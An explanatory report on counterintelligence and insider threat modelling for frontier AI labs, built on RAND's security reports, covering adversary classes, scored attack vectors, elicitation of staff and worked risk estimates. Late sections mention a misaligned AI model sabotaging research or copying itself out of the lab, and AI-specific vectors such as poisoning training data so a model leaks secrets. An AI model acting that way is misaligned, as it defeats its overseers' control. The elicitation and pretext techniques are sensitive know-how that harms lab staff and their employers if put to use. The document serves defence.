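# Counterintelligence and insider threat models for AI research labs

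## What an AI lab must protect, and from whom

Counterintelligence means detecting and preventing attempts by rivals or foreign intelligence services to obtain an organisation's secrets, and misleading those who try. It began as a task of governments, but the companies that train the most capable AI models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, now do it too. Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI has hired from the CIA, and that Anthropic has hired people from US intelligence to look for risks among its employees.

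A lab planning its defences needs a threat model, which is a structured account of what it must protect, from whom, by which routes an adversary could take it, and which defences protect against each route. It must cover people and buildings as well as computer networks, because much of what a lab holds can leave through any of them.

### Model weights and algorithmic insights

A trained AI model consists largely of its weights, a very long list of learned numbers. Anyone with a copy of them and suitable hardware can run the model. Sella Nevo of RAND, a US non-profit research organisation, explained why thieves want the weights in an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*. He cited estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4 cost $78 million to train and Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million, excluding talent and infrastructure. Running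 a finished model usually cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one), and a thief pays only this running cost. The thief also escapes the developer's controls, because nobody monitors a private copy and a little further training removes the model's built-in refusals.

Nevo said that whether stolen weights lose their value once the next generation of models appears depends on the thief's purpose. Obsolescence matters in a race between countries, though a theft might still save years. But if someone wants to do one terrible thing and the stolen model is capable of it, the model remains just as useful for that purpose after a better one appears a few months later.

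*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, including Nevo (2026), defines algorithmic insights as the techniques, methods and design know-how that materially improve AI systems. Some concern training, such as the transformer (the design behind today's language models) or a new way of cleaning data. Others improve a model after its main training, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's judgements of a model's answers to steer its later behaviour. Still others make a finished model cheaper or more capable when it is used. The definition excludes weights, raw datasets and anything already public.

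Stealing insights makes economic sense because they accumulate quickly. Between 2012 and 2023, the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance in language models halved about every eight months, so the same hardware achieved roughly 2.8 times (2^1.5) as much each year. Developers have meanwhile increased the computing power behind frontier models about fivefold a year. Together, these rates multiply effective computing power by around fourteen each year. An adversary who cannot buy enough chips can make up part of the gap by stealing the methods.

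The most obvious difference between weights and insights is size. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, which takes about 22 hours to send at 100 megabits per second. A security team can set an alarm for outgoing transfers of that size. It can also cap the transfer rate. At one megabit per second, the same copy takes about 93 days. An insight may fit in a few spoken sentences. A hundred English words take less than a minute to say and come to about 600 bytes, less than a billionth of the size of the weights. The size of the weights helps the defender only on the network, however, because a terabyte also fits on a pocket-sized drive.

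Location widens the gap. A lab can keep weights on guarded servers and off laptops altogether, which RAND's earlier report *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) expects at the second of its five levels of defence. Insights turn up in code, documents, chat messages and researchers' heads. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe them by six characteristics:

- Size: one person can memorise a tuning trick of a few lines, but not a training pipeline of tens of thousands of lines.
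- Access: the more employees and contractors need an insight for their work, the more people can leak it.
- Medium: an insight may live in source code, a design document, a slide deck or an expert's memory, and each calls for a different method of collection.
- Observability: outsiders can sometimes infer an insight from a released product. They quickly noticed the idea of reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, whereas a subtle training trick may leave no outward sign.
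- Transferability: some techniques work across many models and kinds of hardware, others only in a niche.
- Shelf life: an advantage may last weeks or years, until the field moves past it or somebody else finds it independently.

Size, access, medium and observability affect how hard an insight is to guard, while transferability and shelf life affect how much a thief gains from it. An insight often exists in several media at once. A training recipe, for example, can be stolen as code, as a document or through conversation with the people who wrote it.

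Brass-Gershovich and colleagues see no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to protect. The transformer's attention mechanism changed the whole field, yet it is compact enough to leak through an overheard phone call. Their view is a judgement informed by a workshop and interviews with twenty specialists, and nobody has measured the correlation. Still, the example is a problem for any lab that plans to secure a few large files and worry less about the rest.

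Whether stolen weights or stolen research insights do more damage depends on the thief. Weights give the thief a working model immediately and can also reveal some of the methods used to build it. An insight gives the thief nothing to run, but it can improve every model the thief trains afterwards. For example, an adversary who had learned of reinforcement learning from human feedback before its publication would have benefited across successive generations of models. Using such knowledge requires computing power, data and engineers, which a rival lab or a large state has but most thieves lack.

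### Plans, conversations and staff

Labs also hold secrets that are not technical. Release dates, training schedules and negotiating positions soon go out of date, but a rival who learns them in time can act on them. Executives discuss these matters together, which makes their meeting rooms a target. In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had found a recording device in an executive conference room. According to a court filing described in *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*, a Reuters story published by NDTV, the engineer charged over the device had also searched for internal documents on executives' visits to Saudi Arabia and on which company officials were likely to meet Saudi ministers.

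Staff are both an asset and a route to the lab's other assets. A competitor can acquire the insights they carry in memory by hiring them. Randy Watt, whose firm carries out security assessments, says spies may also be looking for personal secrets they can use to exploit or blackmail individuals (*AI companies play cat-and-mouse with secret-stealing spies*, a Wall Street Journal story in Mint).

Nevo used a calculation to show the difficulty of relying on trust. Suppose a chief executive has 50 employees, is 98 per cent confident in each of them, and lets them all read the weights. If the risks are independent, the chance that none of them leaks is 0.98^50, or about 36 per cent. The 2 per cent risk per person is an illustration, not an observed rate of betrayal. At that rate, cutting the number of readers from 50 to ten raises the chance of no leak to about 82 per cent, and having fewer readers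 also helps at other rates.

### Counterintelligence, insiders and deception

The US government uses "counterintelligence" to mean work against foreign adversaries. Executive Order 12333, the basic order on American intelligence work, describes activities to "identify, deceive, exploit, disrupt, or protect against" espionage, sabotage and similar acts on behalf of foreign powers, organisations or persons (quoted in the Congressional Research Service overview *The National Counterintelligence and Security Center (NCSC)*, 2018). TaoSecurity's *Defining Counterintelligence* (2018), a practitioner's note, limits the strict meaning to work against the intelligence services of foreign states. A company has reason to use the word more broadly, because it loses the same secret whether the spy works for a foreign government or a competitor.

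Ordinary IT security protects systems against any attacker by patching software, checking passwords and recording who opened which file. Counterintelligence involves finding out who wants the secret, whom they have approached and what they already know. Patrick Henry College's *The neglected element* says that nearly everyone confuses counterintelligence with security, although an earlier wording of the executive order expressly excluded personnel, physical, document and communications security from the definition of counterintelligence. A lab needs both, and its insider threat programme combines them. The National Insider Threat Task Force's *Insider Threat Guide* (2024), written for US agencies with classified information, requires such programmes to cover information outside the network and people with physical access to it.

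Official definitions of an insider have broadened. In early 2023, *People risks for users*, from the UK's National Protective Security Authority (NPSA), still defined an insider as someone who exploits, or intends to exploit, legitimate access for unauthorised purposes. Since May 2023, NPSA has counted anyone who has, or previously had, authorised access to or knowledge of an organisation's resources. It uses "insider threat" for insiders who intend to cause harm or are likely to. *Defining Insider Threats*, from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, has almost identical wording to NPSA's new definition. An older US definition, which *Insider threat mitigation* attributes to the National Insider Threat Task Force, covered only people with current access.

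The words "previously had" and "knowledge" matter for an AI lab because researchers keep their insights after they leave. The wide definitions are less useful for modelling theft, since they make every employee an insider. For that purpose, an insider is anyone who misuses legitimate access, knowingly or not, whether an employee, a contractor, a long-term guest or a former employee. The definition includes unknowing misuse because, as NPSA's *Insider risk mitigation digital learning* points out, some insider events are accidents and mistakes.

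Human intelligence, or HUMINT, means obtaining information through people, by recruitment, pressure, deception or conversation. For example, a foreign service might pay an engineer for documents. Social engineering means deceiving or persuading a person into giving access or information, as when a caller talks a new employee into reading out a login code. The pretext is the false identity or reason that makes the request seem legitimate, here the caller's claim to work for the IT help desk.

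Elicitation draws out sensitive information through apparently innocent conversation. Mint describes a scenario from OpenAI's staff training in which a spy regularly brings a child to a San Francisco playground, befriends an employee who is there with their own child, and asks about work during small talk. Being a fellow parent gives the spy a pretext for the conversation. Monitoring software would not record any of this because no computer is involved.

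### Adversaries and their motives

RAND ranks attackers by resources and access in five classes, from amateurs to the priority operations of the strongest states. Motive, which is separate from this ranking, largely determines which asset an attacker targets.

Competitors have the most to gain from a lab's insights, plans and people. A company that can train its own frontier model could hardly sell a rival's model openly, but a better training method would improve everything it builds. Hiring a rival's employees is a lawful way to gain expertise, but it also creates opportunities for theft. Mint mentions litigation between OpenAI and Apple over claims that poached employees took confidential files, and a similar claim by xAI against an engineer who left for OpenAI.

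Criminals want money and will take whatever they can sell or hold to ransom, including customer data. They may steal an insight even if they can't use it themselves. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that a thief without computing power could sell it to a better-resourced buyer, so a criminal theft may end up serving a state.

States want economic and military strength, and they want to know what a lab's leaders intend. Stolen weights would give them a capable model immediately, and stolen insights would let them do more with the chips they have. As an example of the second benefit, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite the Chinese developer DeepSeek, whose V3 and R1 models were competitive with leading US models on several benchmarks after training with reportedly a tenth of the computing power and budget. They credit DeepSeek's methods and do not allege theft. The budget comparison may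 mislead, because DeepSeek's reported $5.6 million covered only the final training run of V3, and analysts put the company's hardware spending at well over $500 million.

Some individuals act from conviction. An activist may believe that powerful models should be public and try to release the weights, and an employee may be more loyal to a cause or a country than to the company. Nevo lists ideology, along with bribery and extortion, among the reasons a trusted employee might steal. A terrorist group would want the model itself, with its refusals removed, to help with an attack.

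An earlier version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling increasingly dangerous models, listed the attackers that one of its security standards was meant to withstand. The list, which appears in a critical forum post, *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, included hacktivists, criminals, terrorists, corporate espionage teams, employees, and state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques. The standard did not cover sophisticated or state-compromised insiders, the threat that counterintelligence exists to deal with.

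### What makes AI labs unusual

Corporate espionage is old, but few industries have concentrated so much value in so few firms. Mint reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are each expected to be valued at more than $1 trillion. In the same article, Phil Venables, a former chief information security officer of Google Cloud, argues that this concentration makes them bigger targets.

The same companies have added thousands of employees in a short time, and an impostor could apply for any of those jobs. Before its stock market listing in November 2026, Anthropic told investors that it had been "targeted by individuals seeking employment under false identities", as Constantin reports. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* adds that the company warned of outside pressure on existing employees. Aviv Nahum, who runs a company selling insider-risk detection tools, doubts in Mint that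 the labs' ability to manage that risk is growing as fast as their payrolls. He has a commercial interest in the problem, and Venables is one of his investors, but Anthropic's filing points to the same weakness.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all employ large numbers of foreign nationals, and China supplies much of the world's top AI talent. A government may be able to put pressure on a citizen abroad through relatives at home, regardless of that person's own loyalties. Employees also move often between rival labs and take what they know with them, so information leaks even without spying.

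Machine learning developed in universities, where researchers discuss their work freely, and NDTV reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have tried to keep some of that openness because it attracts staff and helps researchers develop ideas. Five people familiar with OpenAI's practices told Reuters that the company kept most of its code in a single repository, where anyone with access could see the details of projects unrelated to their own work. The code's density may once have deterred thieves, but AI agents can now search through it. OpenAI replied that much of its most sensitive work is in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the shared one does not contain the model weights.

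## How a threat model is built

RAND has published two threat models for AI labs, and both follow the same steps. The analysts list the assets, sort possible attackers into classes, list the attack vectors, judge which attackers can use which vectors, attach defences, and look for gaps. An attack vector is a single technique that brings an attacker closer to a protected asset, such as bribing an employee or exploiting out-of-date software. The first model, *Securing AI Model Weights*, covers the theft of weights. In July 2026 Brass-Gershovich and colleagues adapted the method to algorithmic insights.

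Both reports address what security a lab would probably need if it wants to protect a given asset against an adversary of a given strength. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues take no position on which insights deserve protection and do not estimate how much damage a particular theft would cause, so a lab has to settle both questions itself.

### Listing the assets

For each asset, a lab needs to know where it is, what form it takes and who needs it for their work. Weights are files, so their location matters most. RAND (2024) considered five settings for protecting them: training, research, internal use, a public service customers reach over the internet, and installation on another organisation's machines. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues dropped this division for insights because an insight often exists in several forms at once, and a defence designed for one form would miss the others.

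The list of assets also depends on which harms the lab considers. Both RAND reports concentrate on breaches of confidentiality, meaning theft, leaks and copying. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft from a cross-industry task force, also covers sabotage and loss of service. Its list of assets therefore includes the data that goes into a model, which an attacker could poison, and the model's outputs, which a rival could use to build an imitation.

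A lab can aim for different levels of protection for different assets. For example, it might want strong protection for its weights and only good commercial practice for its insights if it thinks thieves are more likely to want the weights. Protecting insights more strongly than weights is harder, because weights can reveal some of the methods behind them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore treat suitable protection of the weights as the basis for protecting insights.

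### Classes of adversary and levels of defence

RAND's five classes of operational capacity (OC) describe operations, not organisations. Each class has a matching security level (SL), the level of defence that should withstand operations in that class.

| Class | People and time | Budget | Starting position | Matching defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One person with limited security expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 | No infrastructure or access | SL1 can likely stop them |
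| OC2: professional opportunists | One broadly capable professional, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure | SL2 can likely stop most of them |
| OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months; or an insider with far fewer resources | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure; or, for the insider, access to sensitive resources | SL3 can likely stop them |
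| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber powers | 100 people from several professions, a year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, power to intercept communications | SL4 can likely stop most of them |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the strongest states | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years | Up to $1 billion | Infrastructure and access built up over decades | SL5 "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most of them |

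The budgets rise from one level to the next by factors of ten, a hundred, ten and a hundred. RAND is also less confident in the defences towards the top, where it changes "can likely" to a claim that success is only plausible.

One state can appear in two classes. RAND estimates that the top cyber powers can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but they reserve OC5 operations for a handful of targets. A lab that expects such a state to target it therefore has to judge how badly the state wants what the lab has.

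Each class on the scale has all the abilities of the classes below it. RAND built this single scale by combining funding, skill, headcount, infrastructure and existing access to the target. It calls the scale a simplification and advises readers to adjust it for adversaries that fit it badly.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues keep the same five classes and call their levels of defence insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5. Each level includes the measures for protecting weights at the level with the same number, and adds others. The levels are also cumulative, so a lab at ISL3 has the ISL1 and ISL2 measures in place.

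### Listing the attack vectors

In 2024 RAND collected possible attack vectors from published work and interviews, then searched for real attacks that had used them. It kept a vector if it found one, if most of the experts who commented thought the technique was new but likely, or if several experts reported real uses that never became public. This left 38 vectors.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues used a five-part test, which asks whether a vector:

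- directly helps an attacker reach or learn an insight;
- is feasible, preferably with evidence from practice;
- calls for defences that other vectors do not;
- differs from the 2024 vectors, or needs changes to fit insights;
- is clearly distinguishable from the others to security professionals.

The requirement for separate defences stops the list from growing without limit. Two fraudulent emails with different cover stories count as one vector, because the same training and login controls protect against both. Reading a screen over someone's shoulder is a separate vector, because those controls don't prevent it.

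The test left 44 vectors in the same nine categories as in 2024.

| Category | Vectors in 2024 | Vectors in 2026 | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | 3 | Attacking software that nobody has updated |
| Compromising existing credentials | 4 | 3 | Social engineering |
| Undermining the access control system | 4 | 2 | Obtaining a secret key on which the system relies |
| Bypassing the access control system | 3 | 2 | Finding a less secure copy of the data |
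| AI-specific vectors | 5 | 5 | Tricking a model into running code |
| Non-trivial access to data or networks | 3 | 9 | Eavesdropping |
| Unauthorised physical access | 7 | 9 | Entering a building and reaching a server |
| Supply chain attacks | 3 | 4 | Compromising a vendor that holds the lab's information |
| Human intelligence (HUMINT) | 5 | 7 | Bribery |
| Total | 38 | 44 | |

The four categories covering code, credentials and access control shrank from 15 vectors to 10, while the three covering people, buildings and surveillance grew from 15 to 25. These counts don't measure danger, because the length of a category depends on how finely the analysts divide it. But the change makes sense for this asset, because an insight can leak through a conversation or a glimpse of a whiteboard.

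Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe 38 of their vectors as inherited and six as new. The new ones are elicitation, former employees, surveillance from outside a building, surveillance from inside it, looking over someone's shoulder, and poisoning a model's training data so that the model later leaks secrets. But only about 30 of the 2024 vectors reappear under the same or a similar name. Eight, including password cracking, do not reappear, and eight others, including seduction and front companies, are missing from the 2024 list but not marked as new. Anyone comparing scores across the two reports should first check that the vector is the same.

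### Judging who can use which vector

In 2024 RAND scored every vector from 1 to 5 for each class of adversary. Each score covers a 20-point range in the chance of success, from 1 (up to 20 per cent) to 5 (more than 80 per cent). The table shows RAND's scores for some vectors that involve people and buildings.

| Vector | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social engineering | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
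| Bribes and cooperation | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Placing a candidate in a job | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Eavesdropping and wiretaps | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Direct physical access to sensitive systems | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Armed break-in | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Military takeover | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Each score refers to one operation against an average technology company with SL1 defences. The vector succeeds if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, even if the attacker still needs other techniques to steal them. The score also reflects the attacker's willingness to carry out the operation. A state able to storm an office may decide against it because of the consequences, which lowers the score for an armed break-in.

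A low score is less reassuring against an adversary who tries repeatedly. RAND would score a 10 per cent chance of success as 1, but 20 independent attempts, each with that chance, have an 88 per cent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9^20).

The scores come from interviews with 32 experts, including 14 senior staff of frontier AI companies, six government security specialists and two experts on insider threats. RAND collected estimates, showed the experts its draft scores, and held workshops to debate them. Most experts commented on only a minority of the vectors, and RAND encouraged them to focus on scores they thought were wrong. It describes the results as a conceptual "center of mass" of expert opinion, not mathematical averages. It discarded opinions that contradicted known cases, such as a claim that a class of attacker could not do something it had already done.

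The 2026 study had a more formal design and fewer participants. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recruited 20 experts. Ten attended a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025, and the other ten contributed asynchronously. Two weeks before the workshop, participants received worksheets for rating the vectors and defences. The researchers also interviewed eight experts for 45 minutes each, and later asked participants and members of an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, to check the draft.

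The experts rated, in effect yes or no, whether an attack was feasible and whether defences could mitigate it. The researchers combined the answers and converted them to a five-point scale, so the numbers look like those of 2024 but may measure something different. Combined yes-or-no answers show how many experts think an attack is possible, rather than how often it would work. For example, if all 20 experts believe that a route has a 55 per cent chance of success, it scores 3 on the 2024 scale. If each expert is instead asked whether the route is feasible and answers yes, it could score 5.

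Participants worried most about HUMINT, especially employees who unintentionally give away sensitive information in casual conversation, at conferences or on social occasions. They also judged several vectors feasible even for OC1, an amateur with a few days and $1,000: exposed credentials, badly configured systems, former employees, social engineering and attacks through the software supply chain. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues explain that such attacks need little skill because they succeed mainly through the defender's human and process failures.

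All five HUMINT vectors on the 2024 list scored 1 for both OC1 and OC2, whereas the 2026 participants rated human intelligence threats as highly feasible at every level. Part of the reason is surely the difference in assets, since an amateur is unlikely to bribe an engineer into copying a guarded file but may well overhear something useful at a party. The new vectors, the yes-or-no ratings and the change of experts may also have contributed, and the published accounts do not separate these effects.

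### Attaching defences and finding gaps

RAND placed the first defences against each vector at the lowest security level whose matching adversary scores above 1 for that vector. Social engineering scores 3 for OC1, so defences against it begin at SL1. Bribery scores above 1 from OC3 onwards, so defences against it begin at SL3. Placing a candidate in a job first becomes feasible for OC4, so the defences specific to it begin at SL4.

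Eight of the 38 vectors first become feasible at OC4, and a ninth, military takeover, only at OC5. A lab that has ruled out state attackers can save money by leaving these nine aside. But the feasibility cut-off is a choice, because a score of 1 covers any probability up to 20 per cent, and a lab with an extremely valuable asset might not want to ignore a 15 per cent chance of losing it.

RAND used the rule only as a starting point, then revised the levels in several rounds with the experts, partly because defences interact and partly because a lab needs overlapping protection in case one measure fails. The resulting benchmarks are estimates of the minimum that a lab at each level would have in place. RAND warns against using them as a compliance checklist.

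Some general security frameworks have moved away from fixed levels. RAND cites the Cybersecurity Framework from NIST, the US standards agency, which helps each organisation define its own requirements. This allows for differences between organisations, but two labs could reach very different ideas of what "secure against a foreign state" means. RAND considers this tolerable when a company is mainly protecting its own business, but a problem when a theft would also harm the public. RAND acknowledges that fixed levels also carry a risk, because a security team may work through the list and neglect a weakness specific to its own lab.

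Brass-Gershovich and colleagues checked their draft levels by calculating gap scores, which compare how capable the experts thought an adversary was with how strong they thought the defences were. A level was too weak if the adversary's capability exceeded the protection, and stricter and more expensive than necessary if the protection was greater. A lab can make the same comparison for its own defences.

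### A worked example

Suppose a lab has developed a training method that 40 employees know. It exists in code, design documents and their memories. The lab wants to protect it from an OC4 adversary and identifies four routes the adversary could use to steal it. The feasibility scores for the recording device, the stolen login and the planted candidate are RAND's 2024 scores for OC4, using the eavesdropping score for the device. All other numbers in this example are invented.

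| Route | Feasibility for OC4 | Strength of the lab's defence | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elicitation from one of the 40 employees | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Recording device in a meeting room | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Login stolen through social engineering | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Candidate placed on the research team | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The gap is feasibility minus defence. RAND's feasibility scores already assume a company with SL1 protection, so the defence column should include only the lab's protections beyond SL1. Otherwise the lab would count the same locks and passwords twice.

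Stealing a login and eliciting the method in conversation are equally feasible for this adversary, but the lab has spent heavily on login security and done little to prevent elicitation, so elicitation is its largest gap. A team that looked only at feasibility would have ranked the two routes equally.

The lab's total exposure is the chance that at least one route succeeds within a year, which the gaps alone do not show. To estimate it, suppose each point of gap stands for a 10 per cent chance that the route succeeds in that time. The four chances are then 30, 20, 10 and 10 per cent. If they are independent, the total exposure is 1 − (0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9), or about 55 per cent.

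The lab can now compare two projects. Perfect login security would remove the third route and lower the total to about 50 per cent. Cutting the number of people who know the method from 40 to 20 would lower the chance of successful elicitation from 30 to about 16 per cent, and the total to about 46 per cent, if each person carries the same independent risk. Halving the list would therefore reduce the total risk more than perfecting login security, which is already good.

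The second estimate is probably too favourable. An adversary with 100 people and a year will redirect the half of its effort that was aimed at the other 20 employees, perhaps towards those who still know the method. The routes may also depend on each other, since a planted employee could install the recording device. The calculation is still useful because it shows which assumptions the decision depends on, and the lab can change them to see whether the ranking holds.

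### Chaining vectors into a campaign

Real operations usually combine several vectors. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recount that the makers of Stuxnet, the malware that sabotaged Iran's nuclear programme, prepared by setting up front companies and attacking five vendors, and that a mechanic allegedly plugged a USB device into the control systems. The campaign used supply chain attacks, physical access and malicious code, so a defender who studied only one of these vectors would have missed part of it.

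A defender benefits when an attack requires several steps in sequence, because the attack fails if any step fails. Suppose an adversary who wants the design documents from the example must first learn in conversation who keeps them (a 60 per cent chance of success), then steal that person's login (50 per cent), then extend that access to the document store (40 per cent). If each figure assumes that the previous step worked, the whole attack has a 12 per cent chance of success (0.6 × 0.5 × 0.4). Halving the chance of any one step halves the total to 6 per cent.

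An attacker is more likely to succeed if there is more than one way to complete a step. Suppose, again with invented figures, that there is a second, independent way to get the login, also with a 50 per cent chance of success. The chance of getting the login then rises to 75 per cent, and the chance of completing the whole chain rises to 18 per cent.

Security engineers draw such combinations as attack trees. The attacker's goal is at the top, and the ways of reaching it branch out below. Some branches are alternatives, while others are steps that must all succeed. A tree can show which combination is easiest for the attacker, which a list of separately scored vectors can't. But a lab needs a new tree for each asset, and the tree goes out of date when the network or the team changes. A shared catalogue is easier to maintain and lets labs and governments compare their defences in the same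 terms.

RAND relates its list of attack vectors to the cyber kill chain, a model from the defence company Lockheed Martin that covers all the actions in an attack. The vectors are the subset of those actions that directly help an attacker reach and remove the weights. RAND acknowledges that scoring each vector separately leaves out an attacker's skill at combining them, and says this skill influenced the security levels only indirectly, through the experts' recommendations. A lab could use the list to check that it has not missed a route, and draw attack trees for its few most valuable assets.

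### How far to trust the ratings

Twenty experts is a small group for judging 44 vectors against five classes of adversary. The 2026 participants included three specialists in HUMINT attacks but only one each in AI research, AI safety, supply chain attacks and radio-frequency attacks. Some participants from traditional cybersecurity doubted that advanced physical measures, such as soundproofing and shielded rooms, were necessary or worth the cost, while most of those from the intelligence community considered them essential against states. A different mix of participants might therefore have produced different levels.

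In 2024 the experts largely agreed about digital attacks and weaker adversaries. They disagreed much more about physical access, supply chains, HUMINT and the abilities of states. The scores are therefore least certain in these areas, which are the most important for counterintelligence.

Frequencies of real attacks would be better evidence, and researchers have measured them for a few vectors. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite experiments from 2016 in which security testers visited 46 companies and tried to capture sensitive information just by looking, succeeding in 91 per cent of attempts. Nobody can run a comparable trial of recruitment by a foreign intelligence service. Many national security experts also told RAND that the vast majority of the major state operations they knew of had never become public, so the known cases are a poor sample.

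RAND gives several reasons its scores may be too low. States probably have techniques that outside experts don't know about. Estimates based on the cost of an attack can also mislead, because a state that has already built its tools pays little to use them again. RAND also assumed that the attacker was a foreign state acting in secret, so a lab would face a harder task if its own government were willing to use state powers against it.

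People who specialise in a type of attack may also overrate how common it is, because they know many cases of it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues allowed for this when they analysed the discussions, by noting where a participant's background or personal interest seemed to drive the importance given to an issue. Their finding that HUMINT is the top concern is good evidence of what experienced people worry about, but it cannot show that HUMINT accounts for most of the secrets that labs lose.

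The ratings also go out of date. In 2024 RAND marked social engineering, password cracking and all the AI-specific vectors as attacks that could change very rapidly. The later workshop took place 14 months before its report appeared, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect their assessments to need revision. A lab that uses either set of ratings should treat them as a starting point and replace them with its own findings where it has any.

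### Insiders, and insiders with a state behind them

Oddly, the scale puts a disgruntled employee in the same class, OC3, as a ten-person hacking group. RAND groups them because a robust defence against either takes a similar investment, although the measures only partly overlap. The benchmark for SL3 therefore includes the measures against both.

This makes the OC3 scores harder to interpret. Each score describes the most capable actor in the class for that vector, who may differ from row to row. Direct physical access to sensitive systems scores 3, for instance, though an employee may walk past those systems every day and an overseas criminal group may never come near them. A lab should split OC3 into outsiders and insiders before it uses the scores.

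The grouping also delays protection against insiders. SL2 covers only outside opportunists, and RAND notes that insiders are among the biggest risks for a system at that level. A lab could meet the SL2 benchmark and still lack adequate protection against a researcher who sells what they know.

An insider who works for a state is a harder case. A state that recruits a senior researcher combines the access of the OC3 insider, who has little money or expertise, with the resources of an OC4 team, which would otherwise have to gain access first. RAND's scale allows for this through its HUMINT scores, which rate bribery against an average technology company at 4 for OC4 and 5 for OC5. The statement that SL3 can likely stop "insider threats" refers to insiders acting with their own limited means, though it is easy to misread as including those recruited by a state. The earlier Anthropic policy similarly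 excluded sophisticated and state-compromised insiders from its standard.

At ISL4, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect that a state may succeed in placing an employee in the lab, so they limit the damage by dividing the lab's secrets into compartments. Each compartment is open only to the people who need it, so this employee can reach only one. They say such operatives remain difficult to detect, and they regard the government-style clearances of ISL5 as a more direct but still imperfect defence. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether vetting by a private company can be sufficient at SL5, or whether governments must take part. They also count a misaligned AI model that tries to sabotage research or copy itself out of the lab as a distinct form of insider threat.

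A lab can model the state-backed insider as a separate adversary with the access of a senior researcher and the resources of OC4. Many of the vectors for entering the network or the building then no longer matter, because this adversary is already inside. The remaining questions are how much one person can reach and how soon anyone would notice.

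## How outsiders get information from staff

An adversary with no insider at a lab can still learn a great deal from its staff. Employees who answer a friendly question at a conference or type a password into a fake login page usually mean the company no harm. The adversary typically chooses a target, makes contact under a pretext, builds trust, asks for something, and then asks for more.

### From first contact to larger requests

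Researchers at AI labs leave many public traces, including papers that name their co-authors, conference programmes, shared code and social media profiles. An outsider can use these to work out who knows about a project and whom they trust. The US Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency oversees security at companies that do classified work. Its *BTAC Bulletin* (2025) warns that details that seem harmless on their own can help with elicitation and manipulation when combined. It also advises people not to mention a security clearance on job sites, because that makes them more attractive targets. Naming an unreleased project on a public profile could make an AI lab employee a more attractive target too.

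Software can now do much of this research. In *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) used the email addresses of a German university's 7,741 employees to search for public information about them. They found information on 4,010 people, which language models turned into short personal profiles. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026) tested an automated tool that produced accurate profiles in 88 per cent of cases.

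The adversary then needs a pretext for contacting the target. A good one matches something the target already expects, such as a student's question about a paper or an invitation to give a talk. A pretext for entering a building has to pass a check at reception, but sitting at the target's table may be enough to start a conversation.

Building trust with staff can take months. The spy in OpenAI's playground scenario, for example, has to return repeatedly. Few criminals would spend that long, but a state might. RAND's OC4 class, which includes state operations, assumes 100 people working for a year.

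The SECURE Center's *What are elicitation attempts?* (2025), a guide for researchers, lists subtle questioning, professional requests, flattery and exploiting expertise as techniques. They work because experts like talking about their subject and correcting mistakes. Suppose a stranger at a dinner praises a lab's latest model and wonders aloud which of two published methods made it so good. A researcher who replies that neither did keeps the real method secret but saves a rival the work of trying both.

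If the target answers the first questions, the requests grow. A contact who began by asking for opinions may ask to see an unpublished draft, or offer a fee for a written assessment. Each request is only slightly larger than the one before, so the target never reaches an obvious point to refuse. By the time they become suspicious, they may have broken a rule and be afraid to admit it, which the adversary can use to extort or recruit them.

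It is hard to tell an elicitor from a curious stranger in a single conversation. DCSA (2021) therefore asks staff at companies with classified contracts to report any suspicious conversation, and counts elicitation among the contacts those companies must report to the government.

### Conferences, recruiters and collaborators

Conferences suit elicitation because strangers are expected to ask each other technical questions there. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point to poster sessions, dinners and receptions, where people are less careful than at work, and add that elicitation can also happen in online technical forums and chat groups. An adversary at a conference can also ask several people from one lab the same question and compare their answers.

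A false recruiter has an even better pretext for asking questions, because candidates expect to talk about their current work and want to impress. Employees move between AI companies so often that a message from an unknown recruiter is normal. DCSA says that legitimate employers respect classified and sensitive boundaries during negotiations, and tells people to report job approaches to their security or counterintelligence office. Reporting a recruiter is awkward at a private company, because it may suggest that the employee is thinking of leaving. A lab would probably hear about more approaches if staff could report them without saying whether they were interested in the job. Other outsiders pose as job applicants to get inside the lab themselves.

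People posing as collaborators might propose a joint paper, ask for comments on a draft or offer paid consulting. They might also ask for help reproducing a published result. Researchers often get such requests from honest colleagues, and answering may reveal exactly the details the lab left out of its paper.

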